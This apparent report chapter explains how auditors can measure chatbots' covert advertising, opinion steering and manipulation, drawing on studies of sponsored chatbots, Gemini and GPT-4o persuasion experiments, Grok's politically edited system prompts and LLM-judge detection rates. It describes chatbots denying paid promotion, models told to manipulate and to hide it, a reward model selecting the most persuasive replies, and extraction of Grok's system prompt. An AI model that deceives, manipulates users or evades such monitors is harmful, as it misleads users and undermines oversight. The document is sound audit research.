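If users could spot steering, companies would have a reason to avoid it and auditors could rely on complaints. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether users can, using a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers. They randomly assigned 179 people to a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or advertisements labelled "sponsored", and asked them to complete several tasks.

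About half of the people whose chatbot labelled its advertisements did not notice the label. Many people noticed that the chatbot named products but took this for ordinary advice. People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated its answers as more credible and helpful than people who used it without advertisements did, and some mistook the advertisers' links for references. One participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no, so an auditor can't rely on a chatbot's answer to that question either.

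Each group had only about 30 people, and the chatbot advertised in every answer where the product was even remotely relevant, which a commercial service might not do. Tang and colleagues point out that rarer advertisements might be less annoying but even harder to spot.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people chose as well as what they noticed. In their experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so unaffected people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

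| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detected the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

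People who noticed a bias named the books they thought were being promoted. The last column gives the average share of those books that were actually sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The results were similar for all five models behind the chatbot.

Showing sponsored books first made little difference, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot said about them. An audit that recorded only the order of products would have missed this. The label and warning reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Hiding the persuasion weakened it more, reducing the steering effect from 41 points above chance to 21. A company might still accept weaker persuasion to lower its risk of being caught.

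These readers did not clearly lose anything. They could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. The sponsored books were chosen at random and were free to participants, so there was no reason to expect them to be worse value. The same amount of steering could be expensive for customers in a shop that promotes its most profitable products, so auditors should report the steering effect and the cost separately.

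### When the preference is in the weights

All of these experiments steered the models with text, either instructions or an advertisement placed before a question. Researchers could include the text in one request and leave it out of the next. If a company trained the preference into the model instead, there would be no text to remove. Wu and colleagues say they did not test reward-based training.

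Some conclusions still hold when the steering comes from training instead of an instruction. The steering effect is defined the same way, and the auditor must keep the same conditions constant. Users would probably be no better at noticing the steering, since they see only the answer. The numbers do not carry over, because Grok's 83% measures how it responded to a suggestion, and training could produce a stronger or weaker preference. The comparison table worked well against an instruction, but users cannot count on it against training, because a model trained to favour a sponsor might also leave out the best rival.

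An auditor can look for a trained preference by swapping brand names. The model gets descriptions of two flights, one labelled with the sponsor's name and the other with a rival's, and then the same descriptions with the names exchanged. A model that ignored brands would choose the sponsor half of the time across both versions. If it chooses the sponsor 65% of the time, it favors the sponsor's name by 15 percentage points.

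But the name may be popular for innocent reasons. The model could have read thousands of good reviews of that airline, the same problem that makes DarkBench's brand-bias scores hard to interpret. If the auditor knows when the sponsorship began, and has results from a model version released before then, a comparison over time can help:

effect of the deal = (change in the sponsor's rate) − (average change for similar brands that did not pay)

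Suppose the sponsoring airline's rate rises from 50% to 65% in the first version released after the deal, while similar brands gain an average of 3 percentage points. The deal's estimated effect is then 12 points. This estimate could still be wrong if the airline improved its service in the same months, and an auditor can't make it if the deal is secret.

Outsiders can test whether a model favours a product by swapping product names in a prompt and comparing the answers. They would struggle to show where a preference came from without access to the model's training data or fine-tuning. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is too pessimistic in arguing that users without this access cannot audit whether answers subtly favour a product.

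### What Amazon's shop lets auditors compare

Online shops are easier to audit in one respect, because paid and unpaid recommendations appear on the same page. Researchers have used this to study self-preferencing, in which a company that runs a marketplace favours its own products. Amazon sells its own brands, known as private labels, in competition with other sellers on its site.

*When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021) compared organic recommendations on Amazon's product pages, such as "Customers who viewed this item also viewed", which come from shoppers' behaviour, with sponsored ones, which are advertisements. It found that the sponsored recommendations promoted Amazon's private labels much more than the organic ones did. Advertisements are supposed to favour whoever pays for them, but when Amazon's own brands fill the advertising spaces, Amazon is paying itself.

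*Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) applied a similar comparison to Amazon's search results. In one example, only the first sponsored product was also among the top five organic results. Amazon labels its sponsored results, but the paper cites survey evidence that almost half of consumers could not tell them from organic ones.

This method is practical for outsiders because it needs no control over who pays. But Amazon also produces the organic recommendations, so if those already favoured its private labels, the comparison would understate the bias. The method also needs an unpaid list to compare with the paid one, and there isn't one when a chatbot includes a promotion in its only answer.

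### Can outsiders check the ads in ChatGPT?

ChatGPT displays advertisements separately from its answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January a plan to show labelled advertisements at the bottom of answers to adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. It also promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", which it calls answer independence. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that testing began in the United States on 9 February.

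ChatGPT's advertising programme has grown quickly. *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, by Evertune, a company that tracks brands in chatbots' answers, lists Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand among the first countries it expanded to. OpenAI then added 31 countries in Europe and announced that India would be next. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, its guide for advertisers, OpenAI matches advertisements to the current conversation and, if the user has allowed personalisation, to some of their wider activity in ChatGPT. It doesn't show advertisements on more expensive plans or on accounts it identifies as belonging to children.

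At first OpenAI also excluded sensitive topics such as health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads. Southern (2026) reported this in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* and counted four changes to the rules since March.

The drug-ad experiment would apply to ChatGPT only if the model could read an advertisement before answering. An advertisement that OpenAI adds below a finished answer cannot have changed that answer. However, OpenAI has suggested that users may soon be able to ask an advertisement questions, which could bring its text into the conversation. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines other services that already insert advertisements into the search results and other data that an AI agent reads while it works.

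In March, OpenAI reported that the pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that answers are independent, because participants in the experiments by Tang, Salvi and their colleagues mostly failed to notice when a chatbot was promoting something.

The first detailed study of these ads appeared in August, when Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published "The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads". Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they created 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. They used the accounts to hold more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts, and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one for every 35 conversations.

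Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an advertisement by 0.98, so for a neighbourhood $50,000 richer, the odds were multiplied by 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not explain the income pattern, which might come from advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or the conversations themselves. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) later presented the analysis to a wider audience.

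The team found that the advertisements were clearly separate from the text of the answers. This confirms the visible part of OpenAI's promise, but it doesn't show whether buying advertisements makes ChatGPT recommend a company more often. Counting how often answers name the company advertised below them wouldn't show this either, because OpenAI picks advertisements to suit the conversation. A question about grocery delivery may lead to both an answer that names a delivery company and an advertisement from that company, even if neither influenced the other.

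Matched pairs could test the promise more directly. OpenAI lets free users opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages. An auditor could open many pairs of identical free accounts, opt one randomly chosen account in each pair out of advertisements, and ask both the same shopping questions. If the accounts with advertisements got more recommendations for advertisers, and all the accounts used the same model version, the answers would not be independent of the advertisements. Similar answers would be less conclusive, because a company could favour its advertisers in everybody's answers.

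To cover that possibility, the auditor could buy advertisements. Suppose 40 small sellers of similar products agree to take part. The auditor records how often ChatGPT recommends each of them, pays for advertisements for a random 20, and measures again a month later. Random selection makes it unlikely that the advertised sellers were already improving faster than the others, and the auditor knows exactly which sellers were advertised and when. The auditor needs nothing from OpenAI except the advertising service it already sells. The test could not detect a private arrangement with a large retailer, and the auditor would have to repeat it after each model update in case OpenAI had trained the new version to favour its advertisers.

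## How can an auditor measure manipulative persuasion?

An auditor who suspects a chatbot of steering purchases can count how often people choose the sponsored product. Steering opinions is harder to judge, because people often change their minds for good reasons. If a chatbot convinces someone to oppose a new tax, the auditor has to find out whether it gave them reasons or manipulated them.

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do. Rational persuasion offers evidence and arguments that people can weigh and reject. Some definitions of manipulation require that the influence bypass people's ability to reason, others that it exploit a weakness such as a bias or a fear, and others that it deceive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, combines these ideas. It defines manipulation as influence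 that deliberately bypasses or weakens people's reasoning, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts, and treats deception as a special case. It distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which takes options away by force, and from nudging, which changes how the options are presented.

### A writing assistant with opinions

Suppose a company sets up a writing assistant to suggest arguments for one side of a debate without telling users. Every suggestion is true, and users can ignore any of them. If manipulation requires a false statement, this isn't manipulation, although users may wrongly assume that the assistant is neutral. If manipulation requires exploiting a weakness, the answer depends on whether users' willingness to accept ready-made sentences is a weakness. If it requires bypassing reason, we need to know whether users think the arguments through.

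Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues built such an assistant for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two received suggestions from the language model GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

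Laziness explains only part of this. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side. Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. Posts leaned the assistant's way from the first sentence, whereas they should have shifted gradually if its arguments had convinced people. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that the influence was at least partly subconscious, though they could not establish how it worked.

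Under a definition of manipulation that requires a deliberate act, a model that picked up a one-sided view by accident isn't manipulative, even though it might shift users' opinions as much as a model deliberately trained to shift them. Auditors should therefore measure the shift in opinion separately from deciding whether to call it manipulation.

The 2023 experiment covered one topic. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments with 2,582 people, in which writing with the assistant again shifted participants' views towards the assistant's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Scientific American reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not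 reduce the effect, so a company could disclose the bias and still change its users' opinions.

### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between propensity, meaning how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, meaning whether people's beliefs or actions change. They measured both for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of topic (public policy, finance or health) and country. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

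Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the topic, they rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to Gemini, which the researchers had instructed in its system prompt to promote one side without deceiving anyone or inventing facts. For the rest, the researchers also instructed Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or spending part of their payment. The researchers had made up the funds, supplements and charities, and explained this at the end.

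The table below covers people who began on the opposite side from the one being promoted, and gives the share who switched.

| Topic | Cards | Gemini with a side to promote | Gemini with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Both versions of Gemini changed significantly more people's minds about policy and finance than the cards did. They had less effect on people's actions. About 40% of people who discussed a policy with Gemini were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards, and donations did not rise significantly. The experiments may understate how much more persuasive Gemini is than neutral information, because the cards were one-sided too.

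An LLM judge measured propensity by checking every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when the prompt included instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. The share of people who switched sides was only about 3 percentage points higher with those instructions, a difference that could be due to chance.

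Propensity was therefore a poor guide to efficacy on policy questions. The techniques may still have had an effect. Only about 500 people in each group began on the opposite side, so the difference has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, and the true benefit of manipulation could be as high as 9 points. On health, the version with manipulative instructions changed significantly more minds than the other version. The researchers did not count techniques in those conversations, and they suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health made it less engaging.

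People changed their minds less often when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

An audit needs to measure both efficacy and propensity. Measuring propensity alone misses influence that uses none of the listed techniques. Measuring efficacy alone counts honest persuasion, since people may have followed Gemini's financial advice partly because a conversation helped them understand the funds. It also misses failed attempts. A booking assistant that falsely claims only two seats are left is trying to manipulate the customer whether or not they buy. The law may still require evidence of the result, since the EU's ban on manipulative AI applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely.

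The propensity figures depend on a judge that has trouble with subtle cases. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set chosen to be difficult. On a sample of difficult cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Experts and ordinary people agreed with each other even less. An auditor can trust the large difference between 30.3% and 8.8%, which came from the same judge, more than either number alone.

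The researchers used simulated users to test how Gemini behaves when nobody has given it a side, which neither earlier figure shows. The judge found manipulative techniques in 1.9% of replies when Gemini was told to help the user decide, 22.3% when it was given a side to promote, and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. Simulated users clearly drew out more manipulation than real people did, so these percentages are unreliable. But the increase from 1.9% to 22.3% suggests that a developer can make a model manipulative without telling it to manipulate.

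An auditor would also have to repeat the experiment in every country where the product is sold. People's responses differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries.

### How easily could a developer train a model to persuade?

The Gemini experiments changed only the system prompt. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also tested training, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation:

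persuasive effect = (average final agreement after the conversation) − (average final agreement without it)

The average effect was 9.4 points. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

To make models more persuasive, the researchers collected 56,283 conversations and the resulting changes in people's opinions. They used this data to train a reward model, which predicted how much a person's view would move based on the conversation so far. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to models that large companies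 had already trained extensively.

Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations brought no significant gain. Giving a model personal information about its listener added less than half a point. Telling models to use facts and evidence helped more, and anyone who can write a system prompt could do it. That instruction produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Prompts based on psychological theory, such as reframing an issue around the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

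The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by about 2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across their experiments.

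The number of claims a model made predicted persuasion much better than inaccuracy did, and models that made more claims also made more mistakes. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so falsehoods do not seem to have been what persuaded people. An auditor therefore can't treat inaccuracy as proof that a developer wanted its model to lie. But the Gemini test could miss this kind of persuasion, because its eight techniques do not include giving people many plausible, partly wrong statistics. A model that persuaded people this way could receive a low propensity score, so an auditor should also count and check factual claims.

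Greater persuasiveness also would not prove that a developer had trained for it. GPT-4o's March 2025 version moved opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI does not publish enough about its training for outsiders to tell what caused the change. It could be a side effect of training for something else, such as answers that users like.

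A developer that wanted to produce the same result deliberately would need evidence of what changes people's minds, and ordinary chat logs rarely record people's opinions before and after a conversation. Surveys that do, or a reward model trained on them, would be an important find for an auditor with outside-the-box access. Companies also run such experiments for safety research, as Google did, so the auditor would have to establish whether the product used the reward model to choose replies. Inspecting the weights of the model that writes the replies would not reveal this, because the reward model can be a separate program.

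All these participants were paid to take part. In everyday life, fewer people may be willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes, so the effects on the public could be much smaller.

### What outsiders could tell from Grok's answers

In 2025 users twice noticed Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, echoing Musk's political views. On 14 May it began answering questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had repeated and the country's government rejects. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck got such an answer when she showed Grok a photograph from a dog show. Chatbots' answers usually vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response. She thought they had also made it appear far more often than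 intended by mistake. If Grok had made these remarks only when people asked about South Africa, it would have been much harder to tell that they came from an instruction.

xAI confirmed that someone had changed the system prompt to produce a specific response on a political topic. It called this an "unauthorized modification" by an employee who had circumvented its review process, and promised stricter checks and public system prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what happened to the staff involved.

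Grok's answers could not show whether anyone in charge had approved the change. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that when Fortune asked Grok directly, its reply cited an "instruction I received from my creators at xAI". Even if that was true, the instruction could have come from a rogue employee or from management. An auditor would need the record of who made the edit, who approved it and who knew about it. xAI had also had a warning in February, when it blamed another employee, who had not asked anyone for confirmation, for instructions that made Grok censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

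In July, a different cause produced a similar result. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer to which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and then answered "Israel". Willison could see the search because Grok displayed a summary of its reasoning; the answer alone would not have revealed it. He had also seen two other cases in which Grok looked up Musk's views, and one in which it looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

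Willison persuaded Grok to reveal its system prompt, which did not tell it to consult Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it searched more widely and compared both sides. He guessed that Grok knew Musk owned xAI and looked up his opinion when asked for its own, and he thought there was a good chance this was unintended. Four days after his post, xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction to rely on "independent analysis". The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, so the prompt was not the only cause. But an auditor cannot tell from the outputs whether Grok learned to defer to Musk by accident or because training rewarded it, and xAI's quick response is consistent with either.

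The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a more systematic test, in which *New York Times* reporters recreated older versions of Grok with the system prompts from different dates and asked each version 41 political questions. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

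Some of the changes followed public complaints by Musk about Grok's answers, and that timing is better evidence of purpose than the answers themselves. But the method depends on having the right prompts. Willison found that xAI's published prompt history was missing a line the company had blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July.

The *Times* measured what Grok wrote, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. An auditor could test this by randomly assigning people to discuss the same issues with Grok under an older or a newer prompt, and comparing their opinions before and after.

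## Why is manipulation hard to detect when it is rare?

The reporters who tested Grok knew to ask it about politics. An auditor without such a lead has to search ordinary answers for any kind of manipulation. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so an LLM judge reads them and flags the suspicious ones. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav and colleagues tested how well this works. The best judges were right about four times out of five, even without being told what to look for. But if only one answer in a hundred is manipulative, nearly all the answers that such a judge flags are false alarms.

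### How often do LLM judges go wrong?

The researchers sorted manipulation into ten categories: deliberate vagueness, false claims of authority, excessive caution, invented consensus, unsafe computer code, commercial promotion, political slant, echoing the user's beliefs, emotional pressure and disinformation. To score the judges, they needed answers with known labels, so they instructed two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, to manipulate users on certain topics and answer normally on others. One version, for example, promoted Mercedes whenever a question was about cars. They used 400 prompts per category, 4,000 in all, and about half triggered the manipulation. Three people checked a tenth of the answers without seeing the labels, and their majority verdict matched the label in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the category.

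Each judge was tested with three sets of instructions. One described only the category it should look for, one described all ten categories, and one asked only whether the answer was manipulative. In the table, a miss is a manipulative answer that the judge did not flag, and a false alarm is a clean answer that it flagged.

| Judge | Told the category | Told all ten | Told none |
|---|---|---|---|
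| GPT-4.1 | 12% missed, 10% false alarms | 9% missed, 29% false alarms | 20% missed, 19% false alarms |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% missed, 11% false alarms | 18% missed, 21% false alarms | 27% missed, 10% false alarms |
| o3 | 22% missed, 10% false alarms | 33% missed, 13% false alarms | 52% missed, 3% false alarms |

o3 is a reasoning model, unlike GPT-4.1, but it still missed more than half of the manipulation when it had no category to look for. OpenAI has since released stronger models that may judge better, but the newer GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than GPT-4.1.

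Part of o3's 52% average miss rate comes from disagreement about what counts as manipulation. It missed all of the vague answers and 88% of the overcautious ones. A judge not told to count hedging as manipulation might reasonably classify it as caution. Without those two categories, the average would be 42%.

GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and o3 all missed more commercial promotion when told to look for it, which the averages obscure. GPT-4.1 missed 32% when told to look for it and only 3.5% when told nothing, though its false alarm rate was 13% in the first case and 32% in the second. Perhaps open praise for Mercedes did not seem to fit a definition that stresses covert promotion. An auditor should test a judge's instructions on labelled examples before relying on them.

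Srivastav and colleagues regard their test as a best case for detection because each conversation had a single turn and the manipulation was overt and came from a prompt. A company that trained manipulation into a model could make it subtler and spread it over many messages. But the test may understate the judges' accuracy. Each answer had a label for only one category of manipulation, so a judge that correctly noticed another kind could be counted as raising a false alarm.

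### Why most flags are wrong

What matters to an auditor is precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are manipulative. It depends on the judge's error rates and on prevalence, the share of all outputs in which the harmful behaviour is present. Let π be the prevalence, t the share of manipulative outputs that the judge catches, and f its false-alarm rate. A flagged output is either manipulative and caught, which has probability tπ, or clean and wrongly flagged, which has probability f(1 − π). Bayes' rule divides the correct flags by all flags:

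precision = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose GPT-4.1 reads 10,000 outputs without knowing the category, and 1% of them are manipulative. It catches 80 of the 100 manipulative outputs but also flags 19% of the 9,900 clean ones, or 1,881. Only 80 of its 1,961 flags are correct, a precision of about 4%. If half of the outputs were manipulative, as in the testbed, its precision would be 81%.

The flags are still somewhat useful, because a person would have to read about 25 flagged outputs to find a manipulative one, compared with 100 outputs picked at random. But an auditor could not accuse a company based on a single flag. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 19% to 0.8% for even half of its flags to be correct at 1% prevalence.

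Low prevalence can also change which judge or set of instructions is best. The researchers compared the settings by F1, which combines precision with the share of manipulation caught. On their balanced testbed, all three judges scored higher with ten definitions than with none. At 1% prevalence, the definitions would reduce precision for all three because they cause more false alarms. Precision for o3 would fall from 14% to 5%.

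Nobody knows how common manipulation is in commercial chatbots, but some related problems are much rarer than 1%. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The most common severe problem, the potential to badly distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.03% of messages suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It compares finding such messages to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a test with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. Neither figure measures manipulation itself. For example, a user can become attached to a chatbot that has done nothing to encourage it.

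A very low rate can also be misleading. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most questions aren't about politics. If only 1% were, up to 1% of the answers to political questions could be biased. The estimate also depends on how much bias OpenAI's method misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in AI agents that carry out transactions. It concluded that a flag rate near zero reveals almost nothing about the true prevalence. If OpenAI's method caught only a fifth of the biased answers, the true share could be five times as high.

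Better sampling does not solve this problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a second model that produces harmful answers more often, then reweights the results to recover the original model's rate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use no second model and instead take more samples from partial answers that seem likely to become harmful. Both methods reduce the sampling needed to estimate how often a defined event happens, but they cannot correct a judge's errors about which outputs count as that event. At 1% prevalence, GPT-4.1 would flag about a fifth of all outputs, so its flags would not be rare.

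### Comparing flag rates instead

An auditor who wants to know whether a model is biased does not have to identify each bad output. If a clean reference model is available, the auditor can send both models the same prompts and compare how often the judge flags each one. False alarms then matter less, because they should be equally common for both models:

flag rate = f + (t − f)π

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the clean model's flag rate is 19%. A model that manipulates in 1% of its outputs has a flag rate of 0.19 + 0.61 × 0.01 = 19.61%. The auditor needs enough outputs to tell a difference of 0.61 percentage points from chance. A common standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. It gives the auditor a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If p₀ and p₁ are the two flag rates, the number of outputs needed from each model is roughly

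n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

At 1% prevalence, the flag rates differ by 0.61 percentage points, so the auditor needs a sample of 7.84 × 0.3115 / 0.0061², or about 66,000. At 10% prevalence, the difference is 6.1 points and the auditor needs only about 720.

| Judge, told no category | Precision at 1% prevalence | Outputs per model at 1% | Outputs per model at 10% |
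|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 66,000 | 720 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 37,000 | 450 |
| o3 | 14% | 24,000 | 380 |

o3 misses the most manipulation, but it needs the fewest outputs to detect that manipulation is present, because it raises so few false alarms that a small increase in flags stands out.

Outsiders could run even the largest of these tests. It requires two samples of 66,000, and the researchers who studied ChatGPT's advertisements collected about that many conversations in total. At 0.1% prevalence, however, GPT-4.1 would need about 6.5 million outputs per model, because a tenfold drop in prevalence increases the required sample about a hundredfold.

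Auditors should therefore choose prompts that make manipulation more likely. An auditor who suspects commercial steering should ask about purchases such as flights and laptops instead of sampling from all conversations. Some prompts should also come from users who seem vulnerable, in case the model targets them, as the model that Williams and colleagues trained did.

A higher flag rate would give a regulator grounds to investigate, but it would not show which flagged answers were manipulative. Srivastav and colleagues did not test this kind of comparison and left audits across many interactions to future work.

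### Where can an auditor find a clean reference?

When a harm is accidental, the developer wants the comparison to work and can often supply a clean reference model, such as the version from before a faulty update. A developer that intended the harm could hide it by supplying a reference model that behaves the same way. The two models' flag rates would then match no matter how many outputs the auditor collected. A matched-pair test avoids this problem by comparing the model with itself, but the auditor must already suspect which fact to change.

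An earlier version of the same model is a natural substitute. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for a regulator that has approved one version and wants to know whether the current one still behaves like it. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on how the versions will differ in each new batch of answers, based on how they differed in earlier batches. If the versions behave alike, the dollar has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to $20, so the auditor can stop and report a change as soon as it does. The researchers tried this on copies of Llama 3 whose safety training they had removed. Within 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least altered copies almost 80% of the time.

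Removing safety training probably changes far more than one answer in a hundred. More importantly, the test detects only departures from the approved version. If the developer built the manipulation into that version, a later model that kept it would pass. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) has the same limitation. It compares a commercial service's answers with those of a reference model to check whether the service is running that model, but a match would not show that the model is free of manipulation.

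The auditor also has to send both versions the same prompts. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase was clearest after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the researchers could not attribute it to the new models, because the people giving feedback may also have changed.

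Rival models are easier to obtain, and their developers are unlikely to favour the same sponsor. But those developers may all want to hold users' attention, so a comparison could miss a harm common across the industry. Rival models also write in different styles, which can affect the judge's verdicts. In an example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but an LLM judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the judge made the same errors on both models widened the false gap to 33 points.

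The same thing could easily happen with manipulation. If a judge wrongly flags 19% of one model's clean answers and 20% of another's, perhaps because the second model writes more warmly, that one-point difference is larger than the 0.61 points the auditor is looking for. Collecting more outputs would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The base model, meaning the network after pretraining and before fine-tuning, is an imperfect comparison, even though the developer has not yet taught it how to treat users. The developer chose the pretraining text, and outsiders often cannot get the base model of a commercial chatbot. A base model also continues text instead of reliably answering questions, so the judge would be comparing very different kinds of output. It may also already show the behaviour in question. Williams and colleagues note that researchers do not know how much sycophancy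 comes from pretraining and how much from later training.

Even with a suitable starting model for comparison, an auditor who doesn't know what kind of behavior to look for can miss it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a model with a copy that had additional training to assume its user was a woman. Two automated methods for finding differences in the answers both reported that the copy's were shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption.

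An auditor can do without a reference model by having people label a sample of outputs and measuring the judge's errors against their labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both describe the standard correction, which rearranges the formula for the flag rate:

prevalence = (flag rate − f) / (t − f)

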